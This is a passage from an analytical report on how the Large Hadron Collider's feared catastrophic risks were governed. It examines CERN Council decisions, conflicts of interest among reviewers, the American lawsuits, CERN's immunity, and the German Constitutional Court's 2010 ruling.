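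The CERN Council's *Hundred and Forty-Seventh Session of Council* (2008) lists what the delegates decided over two days that June. They voted unanimously on the draft budget, the pension fund's investments, the accounts, the rules on working hours and the purchasing policy. On the safety of the LHC, the Council "took note" of the Scientific Policy Committee's report and its conclusion that there was no basis for concern, and agreed to present the report at the next day's open session. The list contains no vote on whether the risk was acceptable and no decision to start the collider despite a risk.

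At the same session, the Council invited the Scientific Policy Committee to examine the management's plans for heavy-ion runs at the LHC, which involve the kind of collision that had raised fears of strangelets. The aim was to get the most out of those runs. The Council could easily have used the same procedure to ask how likely the safety report was to be wrong, or what risk limit it should meet.

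CERN (2008) announced the outcome in a press release on 20 June. The director-general, Robert Aymar, said the laboratory had "fulfilled every safety and environmental evaluation necessary". The Council's president, Torsten Åkesson, said it had been right to examine "even the most unlikely of scenarios" and cited the 20 experts' endorsement. Neither suggested that anyone had accepted a small risk on the public's behalf.

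Nobody appears to have accepted the risk. The physicists reported at each stage that there was no danger, so the people above them had nothing to accept. Brookhaven's committee had similarly declared the disasters it considered "firmly excluded". This is normal, since governing bodies do not vote on dangers that their advisers consider imaginary. It is also quite reasonable for the vacuum bubble, because the upper bound on its probability is extremely small.

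Taking note of the safety report without voting on the risk is less reasonable for strangelets, where the case for safety relied on theory without a rigorous proof. A small chance of error remained, and none of the groups involved estimated it. If the Council had been obliged to vote, its delegates would have needed an estimate of the risk and a limit to compare it with, and the public would have known which governments had accepted the risk. Because the Council only took note, the physicists who wrote the report in effect made the decision.

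### What governments did for themselves

As the host states, France and Switzerland had more to check than the other members. Their authorities reviewed the beam dump, the carbon block that absorbs the beams when operators switch the machine off. But Lübbert found that their formal environmental assessments could cover only conventional harms, such as air pollution, waste water, noise and lorry traffic during construction.

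Daniel Lübbert, a physicist in the German parliament's research service, finished his paper ten days after the Council met and revised it in September. He asked which neutral body examines such dangers in advance, and who could stop a project against its participants' will. He found no such body. CERN does not belong to the European Union, and no single government can direct it. An international committee coordinates plans for future accelerators, and a European forum ranks proposals for large research facilities, but he knew of no case in which either had studied the dangers.

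Lübbert doubted a standing legal procedure would help, because each disaster scenario is specific to one machine and would probably never recur in the same form. He suggested giving the task to the technology assessment offices that advise the German and European parliaments. These offices normally study technologies meant for mass use, but they know how to hire specialists, handle conflicts of interest and combine separate opinions into one.

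He also looked at the physics himself and judged the danger to be "very low" at the least. This was a useful check from outside CERN, but a limited one, because on black holes he relied mainly on their rapid decay, the assumption that Giddings and Mangano had tried to do without. His paper was background for members of parliament and did not represent the parliament's view.

The critics tried to get the member states to do more. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Critical Request to CERN Council and Member States on LHC Risks* (2010) describes a submission that they sent that March to the states' science ministers and Council delegates. It included assessments by academics in risk analysis, law, ethics and statistics, fields that the 2008 safety group had lacked. The critics made three demands:

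- a neutral risk assessment by people from several disciplines
- further experiments, on the ground and in the atmosphere, to test whether natural collisions really resemble the LHC's
- no large jumps in energy without first studying the results at the previous level.

Critics asked for a broader assessment when CERN was about to triple the record collision energy. By their account, the reply ignored their arguments and repeated that the existing review was sufficient and that a Nobel laureate had agreed with it. CERN went ahead on 30 March, as planned. This report has only the critics' side of the exchange, but their request was modest, and Lübbert had already suggested who might organize such an assessment.

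### Did the reviewers have too much at stake?

Johnson compares CERN to a drug company that declares a new medicine safe on the word of five employees. The five relied on a study by one of them and a scientist who was due to take up a visiting post at the company. He writes that this would be a scandal, and he sees no reason to hold particle physics to a lower standard.

Johnson argues that physicists might tolerate a larger risk than other people would, because they stand to gain more from the experiment. The first draft of the Brookhaven report supports him, since its authors had been comfortable with a bound of one in 5,000. The usual answer is that physicists live on the Earth too and would not knowingly destroy it, but Johnson replies that nobody accuses them of wanting to.

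Career concerns also discourage physicists from objecting. A physicist who objects will look foolish if nothing happens. If the objection stops the machine from ever running, colleagues will blame the objector for a lost opportunity, and nobody will ever find out whether the danger was real. Francesco Calogero, a physicist who had headed the Pugwash disarmament conferences, saw signs of such pressure in the debate about RHIC. He wrote in 2000 that most of the colleagues he had consulted seemed to care more about public relations than about complete objectivity. He thanked several of them without naming them, apparently so that they would not be associated with what he wrote.

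Lübbert accepted that critics could suspect the reviewers of bias, but he doubted that anyone could avoid the problem. National laboratories had once competed with CERN, and their physicists could have judged it as outsiders. By 2008 accelerators had become so expensive that CERN had a near-monopoly. Nearly every qualified expert had worked there or published with someone who had. Any competent panel would therefore face the same suspicion, but that does not make the suspicion justified.

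According to CERN, half of all particle physicists come to the laboratory for their research, which weakens part of Johnson's charge. Giddings's visiting post, for example, is a weak tie in such a field. But this does not excuse the make-up of the 2008 group, because CERN had found five qualified people who worked elsewhere five years earlier.

CERN could also point to checks by outsiders. Its *Safety of the LHC* lists endorsements from sections of the American and German physical societies and from Britain's Institute of Physics. Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, who had complained in 1999 that calling a disaster "unlikely" was not enough, joined Wilczek in declaring the LHC safe. *Physical Review D* published Giddings and Mangano's paper after anonymous referees examined it. Three physicists in Frankfurt reached the same conclusion in their own published analysis.

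These checks differ in value. A society's endorsement shows that its officers trust the work, but not that anyone repeated the calculations. The journal's review is better evidence because CERN did not choose the referees. The Frankfurt physicists did their own analysis, though they thanked Mangano for his comments on it. Together, the outside checks make a gross error in the physics unlikely.

They don't answer Johnson's other complaint, about how much risk the reviewers would tolerate. Only specialists can work out how fast a black hole grows inside a white dwarf, but judging whether the remaining doubt is acceptable doesn't require their training. CERN could have found thousands of suitable people with no stake in the result to make that judgment.

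### Choices for an authorizing body

An authorizing body has several ways to get a risky project reviewed, and the collider disputes show weaknesses in most of them.

The operator's own scientists know the machine best, but they need it to run. The risk of bias is greatest when they also judge their own evidence, as Mangano did. Scientists from elsewhere in the field have a different employer but usually share the same hopes and assumptions, and they may approve a long calculation without repeating it. One warning sign is a review that changes nothing, such as the Scientific Policy Committee's four-page report, which identifies no error in the work it examined and requests no correction.

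Even a rival laboratory can have an interest in finding a collider safe. In 1999 Dar and two other theorists at CERN examined RHIC and found it safe. CERN was planning its own heavy-ion collisions, and a finding against RHIC would have put those in doubt too.

Experts in risk, law or ethics have less to gain from the project, and they can ask what limit applies and how often such arguments fail. But they depend on physicists for every technical judgement. It took specialists, for example, to find the error in Plaga's calculation. A panel without physicists could have accepted his scenario, or dismissed a better objection because its author was an outsider.

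Calogero proposed that a "blue team" assess the danger as objectively as possible while a "red team" tried to prove that the experiment was dangerous. CERN had no official red team. Plaga and Rössler took on the role uninvited, and CERN's physicists answered them only in part. A red team can be too weak, especially if its members hope to work at the laboratory later. It can also keep raising objections indefinitely because, as Lübbert noted, theorists can always construct a theory in which some new particle is dangerous. The authorizing body would have to decide in advance what kind of objection is serious enough to delay the project.

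The CERN Council would also have to vote on the result. If it recorded a vote on a stated level of risk, outsiders would at least know what the members had accepted and whom to hold responsible. A vote would not guarantee care, since delegates may simply follow their advisers, and half of CERN's delegates represent scientists who want the experiments. The 20 governments also cannot consent for the rest of the world.

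All these arrangements work badly if the review comes too late. When the Council met in June 2008, five of the LHC's eight sectors were at or near their operating temperature, and CERN planned to circulate the first beams in August. CERN published the safety report and Giddings and Mangano's paper only after its own committee had endorsed them, which gave outside physicists less than three months to examine them before the first beams on 10 September. A refusal at that point would have left a machine worth billions of dollars idle. Lübbert could find no large research facility that anyone had abandoned for fear of its effects on the environment. The US Congress did cancel a bigger collider in Texas in 1993, after builders had spent $2 billion on it, but cost was a major reason.

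## Challenging the decision in American courts

CERN's Council had never voted on the risk, and the United States had no vote on the Council. An American objector could lobby politicians at home or sue. Walter Wagner sued over the LHC, as he had already done twice over Brookhaven's collider. He lost every time, but no American court ever ruled on whether either machine was safe.

### The suits against Brookhaven's collider

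Wagner first sued in San Francisco in May 1999, two months before *Scientific American* printed his letter. He asked the court to stop RHIC because of a "risk of death". The government replied that it was immune, since nobody can sue the United States without its consent.

People can sue the federal government only if it consents, usually through a statute, and *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* explains why few statutes fit a dangerous experiment. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people claim money for injuries that federal employees cause. It does not let a judge stop an experiment beforehand, and it exempts decisions that involve policy judgement. In 1987 an appeals court applied this exemption to nuclear weapons tests and rejected claims for radiation injuries. The Administrative Procedure Act lets judges overturn arbitrary decisions by federal agencies, but Congress wrote it mainly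 for agencies that regulate other people, and it is unclear how far it covers agencies' own research.

In March 2000 Wagner tried again in New York, this time under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major projects before going ahead. The judge dismissed the suit within about ten weeks because Wagner had already filed a similar one in San Francisco. The San Francisco case also ended in dismissal in 2001, when RHIC was already running. The astronomer H. Kimball Hansen had given Wagner a sworn statement calling the supernova argument of Dar and colleagues "wholly faulty", but neither court ruled on the science.

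### The complaint against the LHC

Wagner and Luis Sancho filed their complaint about the LHC in Honolulu on 21 March 2008, without a lawyer. They sued the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation, the government's Fermilab laboratory in Illinois, and CERN. They described three possible disasters, involving strangelets, micro black holes and magnetic monopoles, and acknowledged that scientists had competing theories about what the collisions would do.

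According to Conflict of Laws, one of the plaintiffs told the *New York Times* that their strategy focused on the American parties. He did not know whether CERN would appear in court, but including it in the same suit saved money. CERN did not appear, and in July the plaintiffs asked for a default judgment against it. In August the Swiss embassy informed the court that CERN disputed the way the plaintiffs had delivered the complaint.

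With CERN absent, the case depended on the American agencies. The plaintiffs argued that these agencies had helped to build the LHC and so should have prepared an environmental impact statement. NEPA requires this full study of the likely harm, ways to reduce it, and alternatives when a major federal project may significantly affect the environment.

The government responded on 24 June, four days after CERN published its second safety report. It attached the report and maintained that the collider was completely safe, but it also gave several reasons why the judge should not consider the question. One was that the plaintiffs had missed the deadline for suing. As Tan recounts, the government argued that any duty to study the LHC arose in 1997 or 1998, when the agencies committed themselves to the project. With a six-year limit, an objector would have had to sue by about 2004, only three years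 after theorists first showed that the LHC might make black holes. Although the government said the suit came too late, it also argued that the feared injury was still "conjectural or hypothetical", and so too uncertain to sue over.

The physicists Sheldon Glashow, Frank Wilczek and Richard Wilson offered the court a brief in support of the government. Judge Helen Gillmor at first refused it because nothing in it proved that they had been involved in filing it, and it gave no evidence for its arguments. They resubmitted it with sworn statements, and she accepted it on 26 September, the day she dismissed the case. She wrote that she had considered the brief, but her reasons for dismissal do not depend on physics.

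Wagner apparently tried to use the physicists' first brief to help his own case. Atlantic Legal Foundation's *But the World Might Explode*, which summarizes the brief they filed in the later appeal, says they thought he had misinterpreted the first one in a way that implied support for him.

### Why the judge dismissed the case

Gillmor had already rejected part of the complaint at a hearing on 2 September, ruling that the European precautionary principle and a European Commission action plan on science and society, both invoked by the plaintiffs, were not part of American law. The remaining claim was under NEPA. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii had power to hear that claim only if American participation in the LHC was a "major Federal action". No fixed rule defines this term, but courts in earlier cases had considered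 how much of the money was federal and how much control the government had.

The Department of Energy had contributed $450 million to construction and the National Science Foundation $81 million. The government put the total cost at $5.84 billion, so its share was

531 / 5,840 ≈ 9%

In earlier cases, courts had found no major federal action where the federal share was 10%, 6% or 1.6%. Gillmor noted that other documents suggested a far higher total cost, which would make the American share even smaller. The agencies also planned to help pay for running the machine, including $72 million from the Department of Energy for 2009. Gillmor left this money out of the calculation because the agencies had budgeted it but not yet spent it.

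The evidence on whether the United States controlled the collider was even less favourable to the plaintiffs. Under a 1997 agreement, the United States helped to build 38 of the collider's roughly 1,890 superconducting magnets and two of its four large detectors. As an observer on the CERN Council, it had no say in how CERN ran the machine. The plaintiffs disputed this at the hearing but produced no substantial written evidence, and they had to prove that the court had jurisdiction.

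This reasoning makes sense for a law about the conduct of American agencies. If the government has little influence over a project, its environmental study will probably change little. But the test measures the government's share of the project, not the harm the project might do. A 9% share in a machine that could destroy the Earth counts the same as a 9% share in a bridge. If a dozen countries split the cost of such a machine evenly, each would pay about 8%, and laws like this one would not require any of them to study the danger.

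Gillmor ended by saying that the debate concerned more than just the physicists. She noted that Congress had given the LHC more than $500 million, but she did not think Congress had passed NEPA to let people have this debate in court. Quoting a 1983 Supreme Court decision, she wrote that "the political process, and not NEPA, provides the appropriate forum" for disagreements about policy.

*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* objects that this reasoning is backwards. An impact statement is supposed to inform the public so that the political process can work, which makes a preference for politics a poor reason to withhold one. The criticism is fair, but Gillmor's remark was not the basis of her ruling, since she had already decided that the law did not apply. Relying on politics also posed a practical difficulty. American voters could press Congress to withhold money, but the construction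 money had already been spent, and their government had no vote on whether to start the machine.

### What a victory would have brought

Even if Gillmor had ruled that NEPA applied, the plaintiffs could not have used it to ban the collider. Johnson points out that the law would have required only a pause while the agencies wrote an environmental impact statement. Opponents might have used the time to organize, but the court would not have made the final decision.

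An earlier case in the same Hawaii court shows how little an impact statement can achieve. In 1997 opponents of NASA's Cassini mission to Saturn tried to stop the launch because an accident might scatter the plutonium on board. NASA ran the mission itself, so NEPA clearly applied, but the plaintiffs lost because NASA had already studied possible accidents and their health effects. The judge refused to "second guess the expertise of the federal agency" and checked only whether it had considered everything the law required.

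An environmental impact statement on the LHC might still have been useful. The agencies would have had to discuss alternatives, such as raising the collision energy in small steps, as Plaga wanted, and the public could have read their reasons for accepting or rejecting each one.

### The appeal

Wagner appealed. By the time three judges heard the case in June 2010, the LHC was already colliding protons at half its design energy. On 24 August the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in a three-page ruling, *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), because it found that Wagner lacked standing, the right to bring a case. Gillmor had not considered standing and had instead decided that NEPA did not cover the project.

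Standing in a federal court has three parts, and Wagner failed all of them:

- **Injury.** A plaintiff must have suffered an injury or face a "credible threat of harm". The judges wrote that Wagner had at most alleged "potential adverse consequences", and that a speculative fear of future harm was not enough. This applied even though he was complaining about a missing document. Someone who objects that an agency skipped a required procedure must still show that he stands to be hurt.
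- **Cause.** The defendant must be responsible for the injury. CERN had proposed and built the collider and controlled it completely. The destruction of the Earth would therefore be "in no way attributable" to the American government's failure to write an impact statement.
- **Remedy.** A ruling for the plaintiff must be likely to prevent or repair the injury. Wagner had never properly served CERN, meaning that he had not delivered the legal papers in the required way, so it was not a party to the case. An order against the American agencies would have left the collider running.

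The last two parts are hard to dispute, because CERN could have ignored even the most alarming statement from the American government. Either part was enough to defeat the claim, so the judges did not need to decide whether the threat was credible. They did so anyway, in a few sentences that cite earlier cases but no physics. They also marked the whole ruling as not for publication and not a precedent, so it does not bind judges in later cases.

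### What the courts decided and what they left open

| Question | District court, 2008 | Appeals court, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Did NEPA cover the American contribution? | No | No ruling |
| Did the European precautionary principle bind the United States? | No | No ruling |
| Did Wagner have standing? | No ruling | No, on all three parts |
| Had he sued too late? | No ruling | No ruling |
| Could an American court stop CERN itself? | No ruling | No ruling, because CERN was not a party |
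| Was the collider safe? | No ruling | No ruling, though the judges saw no credible threat in what he alleged |

The press often treated the dismissal as a ruling on safety. Astroengine's *LHC "Doomsday Lawsuit" Scrapped by Sensible Hawaiian Judge* (2008) announced that the collider was now "officially safe in the eyes of the law", although the same article reported that the court had no jurisdiction. CERN's spokesman made a similar mistake when he told Scientific American that the case had no scientific basis and that he was glad the court "sees it that way". Judge Gillmor had expressed no such view. Her order quotes the safety report's conclusion that there was no basis for concern, but only to describe the government's position.

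ABA Journal's *Judge Tosses Doomsday Lawsuit for Lack of Jurisdiction* reported the ruling correctly but added that the first test on 10 September had proved the allegations untrue, at least so far. No particles collided that day, so the test could not show what collisions might do. Zyga (2010), in *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*, correctly reported that the appeal failed to show a credible threat. The judges had ruled only on what Wagner submitted, but readers could easily mistake that phrase for a scientific finding. A better-prepared plaintiff might have submitted Plaga's paper or evidence from a physicist.

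The claim against CERN also remained untested. Conflict of Laws notes that the plaintiffs argued only one of the possible grounds for federal jurisdiction, and that the ruling did not prevent a case in a state court. Johnson argued that CERN's immunity did not extend to the United States and that its dealings there, for example in Illinois, were enough for a court to hear a case against it. No judge has considered this argument. He also raised the possibility that Hawaii's courts might have authority over CERN solely because the feared accident would destroy Hawaii.

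Sancho called the suit "an unbelievable success" because it had drawn attention to the issue and, he believed, pressured CERN into a safety study. CERN's spokesman called this "absolute nonsense", and the dates support him, since CERN had set up its second review group in 2007, before the suit.

### A harm that can be challenged only in advance

Requiring plaintiffs to show a credible threat usually does little harm, because someone whose fear is too speculative today can sue for compensation if the injury happens. After a collider disaster, no plaintiff, defendant or court would remain. Anyone who wants a judge to review the risk therefore has to sue beforehand, when the harm is bound to look speculative. Waiting for stronger evidence might not help, because a black hole could grow unnoticed inside the Earth for thousands of years, and by the time anyone detected it, an order to switch off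 the collider would be pointless.

Judges applying the test also consider how likely the harm is but not how large it would be. The Ninth Circuit didn't set a probability threshold, but if judges dismissed any risk below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 as speculative, nobody could challenge a project with hundreds of thousands of expected deaths.

The government and the three physicists had also argued that a disaster for the whole world is not an injury to anyone in particular. The appeals judges did not adopt this argument, which is weak because being killed is a personal injury however many other people die too. If a claim failed whenever everyone shared the harm, a machine that endangered the planet would be harder to challenge than one that endangered a single town.

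There is still a good reason for some threshold, because if a bare possibility of global disaster gave people standing, judges would face the legal version of Pascal's mugging. In 2009 the Supreme Court moved towards a stricter test in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, when it refused to accept a statistical likelihood of harm as a basis for standing. Mank (2010) expected the decision to matter most in the Ninth Circuit, which had long been more generous to people complaining about skipped procedures. He had earlier proposed asking whether a plaintiff faces a "realistic threat". That test might help someone facing a modest but well-documented risk. It would probably not have helped Wagner, unless judges accepted a lower probability when the possible harm was greater.

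American judges have sometimes intervened because of a risk alone. Johnson's best example is a 1946 case from the mountains of eastern Kentucky, where a mining company was removing the coal pillars that held up the ground above a railway. Experts disagreed about the danger, and the trial judge refused to stop the work, reasoning that a landslide would kill passengers only by an unlikely coincidence. The appeals court reversed, writing that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

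Taken literally, that sentence would forbid the railway as well as the mine, since trains sometimes kill people. The facts were also much stronger than Wagner's. The trial judge had found that the ground would probably slip, and the only doubt was whether it would hit anything. Nobody had shown that a collider would probably make even one stable black hole. But the case does show that a low probability of death need not defeat a claim when the danger has a known cause and the court can stop it.

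Johnson suggests that such cases are rare partly because regulators usually deal with dangers before anyone needs to sue. A parent whose neighbour fires guns in the front yard can call the police. The colliders had no comparable outside authority. The Department of Energy regulates the safety of its own laboratories, and a proposal in the 1990s to transfer much of that job to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission failed. The government owned the machine at Brookhaven and could have switched it off, so cause and remedy would have been easy to prove. A suit there could still have failed solely because the injury was speculative, leaving the decision with the department that wanted to run the experiment.

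## Challenging the decision in European courts

Wagner lost in America partly because CERN never became a party to his case. In Europe, treaties make CERN immune from suit in its member states' courts, so most objectors there took legal action against the governments that fund it and vote on its Council.

### CERN's immunity and the Swiss case

International organizations usually have immunity so that no single member can use its own judges to control a body that belongs to all of them. CERN has immunity under separate agreements with its two host countries, Switzerland and France, and under a protocol of March 2004, which it presented as a way to help its work outside those countries.

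The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Protocol on the Privileges and Immunities* (2007) is the official British text. Article 5 protects CERN from legal process over its official activities, with four exceptions:

- The CERN Council waives the immunity.
- The claim concerns an accident or traffic offence involving a CERN vehicle.
- Someone wants to enforce an arbitration award against CERN.
- CERN has sued someone, who then makes a directly related counterclaim.

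A neighbour who fears that the collider will destroy the Earth cannot sue CERN unless its Council agrees, although a pedestrian hit by a CERN van can. CERN must offer some way to settle claims for damage it has caused, using whatever method it considers appropriate, but this is little use to someone who wants to prevent the damage.

Published accounts of the Swiss case are brief. *Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) lists it among the attempts to stop the LHC and reports that the court dismissed it because of CERN's immunity. MacDonald (2009), in *GAL - and The End Of The World As We Know It*, knew of a Swiss ruling that had rejected a contract dispute with CERN on the same ground. When Markus Goritschnig, a spokesman for the critics' group LHC-Kritik, commented on the post that a Swiss complaint had been dismissed, MacDonald asked whether it had concerned the collider's risks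 at all. On either account, no Swiss judge examined whether the LHC was safe.

Immunity is not always absolute. In a 1999 case about the European Space Agency, the European Court of Human Rights held that immunity depends partly on whether people have a reasonable alternative way to protect their rights. MacDonald noted that courts had set immunity aside on such grounds only in disputes between organizations and their staff. He thought the same reasoning could extend to outsiders whom an organization endangers, but knew of no court that had applied it to them.

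Governments had more power than courts to require precautions at the LHC. Goritschnig pointed out that CERN's 1955 agreement with Switzerland lets the Swiss government take precautions for the country's security. Article 15 of the 2004 protocol preserves the same right for every state that joined the protocol, and Article 22 gives agreements with host countries priority over it. MacDonald was wrong to suspect that the protocol had replaced the 1955 clause and contained nothing like it. The Swiss government could therefore have demanded precautions without any court's permission if it had believed there was a danger.

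### Strasbourg and the United Nations

The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, hears complaints against states. In late August 2008, Rössler, Goritschnig and other critics applied to it, relying on the rights to life and to private and family life. Goritschnig argued that the 20 member states must answer for what CERN does because their delegates make up its highest authority. Applicants normally have to try their national courts first, but according to MacDonald, the group argued that the Swiss ruling on the contract dispute showed this was pointless.

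Swissinfo's *Scientists throw spanner into Big Bang machine* reports that the applicants thought CERN's risk analysis did not meet standard regulations and hoped to start a debate about such experiments. Science 2.0's *Suit Alleges CERN in Violation of Human Rights* reports that they also wanted the LHC shut down until the court had ruled.

The court refused these emergency measures on 29 August, after three days, and gave no reasons. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* made this sound like the end of the case, but added that the court still had to rule on the right to life. Goritschnig made the same point in Science 2.0's *Stop CERN Euro Court Action Slips and Slides Forward* and said the refusal was "not a negative sign as such". But the court grants emergency measures when it sees an imminent risk of irreparable harm. The harm he feared would certainly have been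 irreparable, so the judges presumably did not think the risk was real enough.

A reader on Conflict of Laws quoted a court spokeswoman as saying that CERN could carry out its experiments while the applicants continued their case. In January 2009 Goritschnig wrote that the main complaint was still pending, with two additions. A year later Cartlidge reported that no legal action against the LHC anywhere had led to a decision on the merits. It is unclear how the Strasbourg complaint ended.

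In October 2009 LHC-Kritik announced another complaint, to the United Nations in Geneva. According to the group's notice, reproduced in the blog post *Collider blues* (2009), the complaint would demand an external risk evaluation and focus on the responsibility of Switzerland and France. The obvious recipient was the UN Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints from individuals. But Switzerland had never accepted the committee's power to hear such complaints against it, and the committee's views, unlike a court's judgment, do not bind states. It is unclear whether the group filed the complaint.

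### The German complaint

The German woman who wanted her government to limit the LHC's energy lived in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN. She thought only the energies that older accelerators had reached were safe. She feared that without a limit the planet might have less than five years left, and she thought the limit should stay until experiments or observations had disproved this.

The Administrative Court in Cologne refused the applicant an emergency order on 8 September 2008, two days before the collider's first beams. The Higher Administrative Court in Münster ruled against her in November and again in December. She then filed a constitutional complaint with the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht), which refused to accept it on 18 February 2010 (2 BvR 2502/08).

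Part of the decision favoured her. A complainant must normally finish the ordinary proceedings first, and she had completed only the emergency stage, but the judges excused her because the collider would probably reach the energy she feared before a final ruling. If her fears were correct, she would then lose her rights for good. Unlike the American appeals court, the judges recognized that this kind of harm leaves no later opportunity to sue.

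### What the state must do about an apocalyptic risk

The German constitution guarantees the right to life and physical integrity. German courts interpret this right as giving the state a duty to protect people from dangers that others create, as well as a duty not to harm them itself. Governments have a lot of freedom in how they protect people. According to paragraph 11 of the decision, the state violates the duty to protect only if it does nothing, or if its measures are wholly unsuitable or fall far short of the necessary protection. But officials have a greater responsibility when they enter scientifically unexplored territory, and must gather as much information as they can.

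Paragraph 12 connects probability with stakes. The greater the possible harm to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state must act. The judges gave no formula, but the idea resembles a limit on expected deaths. Suppose a state has to act on a one-in-a-million chance that 100 people will die, and the threshold falls in proportion to the number of deaths. For a danger to the roughly seven billion people alive in 2010, the threshold would be

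10⁻⁶ × 100 / (7 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴

At the top of the scale, the judges replaced probabilities with practical exclusion. If a scientific project might have an outcome of "apocalyptic" proportions, the state of science and technology must practically exclude it. Paragraph 13 explains what the state has to do in different situations:

| What science can say about the danger | What the state must do |
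|---|---|
| Accepted science leaves reasonable doubt about whether harm will occur | Make every effort to recognize the danger early enough to respond |
| Experts discuss a catastrophic or apocalyptic event as possible, or cannot completely exclude it, and the way it could happen is comprehensible | Take suitable precautions, or abstain if the state itself takes part in the risky activity |
| The danger depends on a hypothetical chain of events beyond reasonable doubt | Accept it as residual risk, which all citizens must bear |

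Germany helped pay for CERN and voted on its Council, so it was taking part in the LHC. The duty to abstain is strict, so if the LHC had belonged in the middle row of the table, Germany could not have justified taking part by pointing to the value of the research.

The boundary between the middle row and residual risk is harder to see. Experts may be able to exclude an event "practically" but not "completely", so paragraphs 12 and 13 seem to set different standards. Read literally, paragraph 13 would forbid the state to take part in almost any experiment about which an expert had any doubt. The judges avoided this result by requiring the doubt to be reasonable, and most of the decision concerns what makes a doubt reasonable.

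### The Kalkar ruling

The judges took the rules on practical exclusion and residual risk from the same court's 1978 ruling on a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. The reactor was a fast breeder, a type that makes more plutonium than it consumes. A local farmer had challenged its licence, and the court in Münster asked the Constitutional Court whether the German Atomic Energy Act could validly allow such a reactor.

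The Constitutional Court upheld the law. Under the Act, an operator could get a licence only by taking every precaution that the state of science and technology required, and the authorities had to refuse if engineers could not yet achieve the necessary protection. But the judges would not demand absolute certainty, because human knowledge cannot provide it and the state could approve hardly any technology if it were required. Once a disaster was practically excluded by the standards of science and technology, everyone in a technological society had to share the burden of the remaining uncertainty. Builders later finished the reactor, but it never ran because of politics and cost.

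The LHC decision repeats Kalkar's description of scientific knowledge as merely the latest state of "unrefuted possible error". This amounts to admitting the possibility of argument error, which Ord and colleagues had wanted safety reports to estimate. The German judges instead treated it as residual risk and set no limit on its size. In the earlier example of a safety report that might be flawed, the overall risk was about one in a million, or 7,000 expected deaths in a population of seven billion. Under the court's approach, those deaths would not count if nobody could identify the flaw.

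The legal scholars Kirchmair and Khan defend the court's approach by arguing that there is no right to zero risk. This is a good reply to the complainant, because nobody can prove by experiment that an experiment is harmless before doing it, so her demand would have blocked the LHC indefinitely. The judges added that large-scale basic research would hardly be possible if the state had to exclude every surprise. But the lack of a right to zero risk does not settle how large a risk is acceptable, which is the
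question for critics who accept that some risk is unavoidable, such as Kent, who wanted a very low limit.

### Why the complainant lost

Her complaint failed because the judges found that she had not shown a danger. In paragraphs 15 and 16, they required a complainant to explain coherently how the harm could happen. Isolated warnings were not enough, and neither was telling the government to disprove them. They wrote that without a minimum standard, officials could not tell relevant warnings from "irrelevant hypothetical prophecies".

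Paragraph 24 sets out what a reasonable doubt requires in an advanced science. The person raising it has to respond to attempts to refute it, argue at an adequate technical level and avoid contradicting well-tested knowledge. General distrust of the laws of physics does not count. The complainant relied partly on a theorem that the judges said was irrelevant to the LHC's safety. She also added ideas such as an "atto-quasar", which by her own account nobody had published or even worked out in outline.

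The size of the feared disaster did not excuse these gaps. The judges held in paragraph 26 that the state must act on a warning only if someone has substantiated it, even if the warning is that the Earth will be destroyed. Otherwise, anyone could stop a research project by inventing a terrible enough outcome. This is a sensible way to deal with Pascal's mugging. The larger the harm, the lower the probability a complainant has to show, but she must still explain coherently how the harm could happen.

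The complainant also accused the government of adopting the majority's view without testing it. On this point the judges relied on the separation of powers. The government must consider every scientifically tenable view but need not follow them all, and it is up to the government and the legislature to weigh them. Courts can check whether officials assessed the risk responsibly, but cannot replace that assessment with their own. The judges cited a 1983 decision about American nuclear missiles in Germany both for this limit on courts and for the principle that a grave enough danger lowers the threshold for action. The two principles are in tension, because the gravest dangers then have the lowest threshold for action but get no closer scrutiny from judges.

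In paragraph 21 the judges made the physics look more settled than it was. They wrote that the minority claimed only that nobody had refuted its models, whereas most scientists ruled out even the premises behind them. Yet earlier in the decision they had described the first of those premises, the creation of micro black holes, as uncertain but desirable. The white-dwarf argument covers even stable black holes, so the safety case did not depend on ruling out their creation. The judges mentioned this argument in their account of the science, but in their legal reasoning they relied on the majority's confidence.

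### A danger from an international organization

The judges left open whether the duty to protect applies at all when the danger comes from an international organization to which Germany belongs (paragraph 27). They did not need to decide this, since the complaint had already failed.

A complainant with better evidence would have had to answer this question. Germany had one of 20 votes on the CERN Council and could not lower the collider's energy by itself. The court could have required the government to propose a limit, vote for it or stop taking part, but the collider might still have run, so such a duty might not achieve much. But if the duty does not apply, states can jointly run an experiment that Germany's constitution would forbid Germany to run alone. CERN's immunity makes this gap more serious because it also prevents the people at risk from suing CERN.

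### The later rulings in Cologne and Münster

The Cologne court held a three-hour hearing in early 2011, in which Rössler debated two scientists who spoke for CERN. According to the critics' account, published by OpEdNews, the court called on the German government to convene a conference on the collider's risks. But they quoted the presiding judge, Hans-Martin Niemeier, as saying only that "it should be possible" to discuss the two CERN safety reports at such a conference. The court rejected the case, so his remark did not oblige the government to do anything.

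The Higher Administrative Court in Münster rejected the appeal in October 2012. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* quotes an automatic translation of the state justice ministry's announcement, which described danger from the LHC as "impossible" according to current science, given CERN's 2003 and 2008 safety reports. Ellis and colleagues were less categorical about strangelets in the 2008 report.

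The emphasis on these two reports is troubling, because the critics' main complaint was that CERN had assessed its own machine. The ruling also came too late to affect the main experiment. CERN had announced a new particle that might be the Higgs boson three months earlier, according to AFP's *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012).

### Did the court set a strict standard?

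As written, the German standard is far stricter than any in the American rulings. It lowers the threshold as the stakes rise, requires that an apocalyptic event be practically excluded, and can oblige a participating state to withdraw. In the LHC case, however, the government met it by accepting what most physicists said. The Bundesverfassungsgericht noted the lower courts' finding that the government considered a danger excluded, but did not mention any study the government had carried out or commissioned. Lübbert had written his paper for parliament, not for the government.

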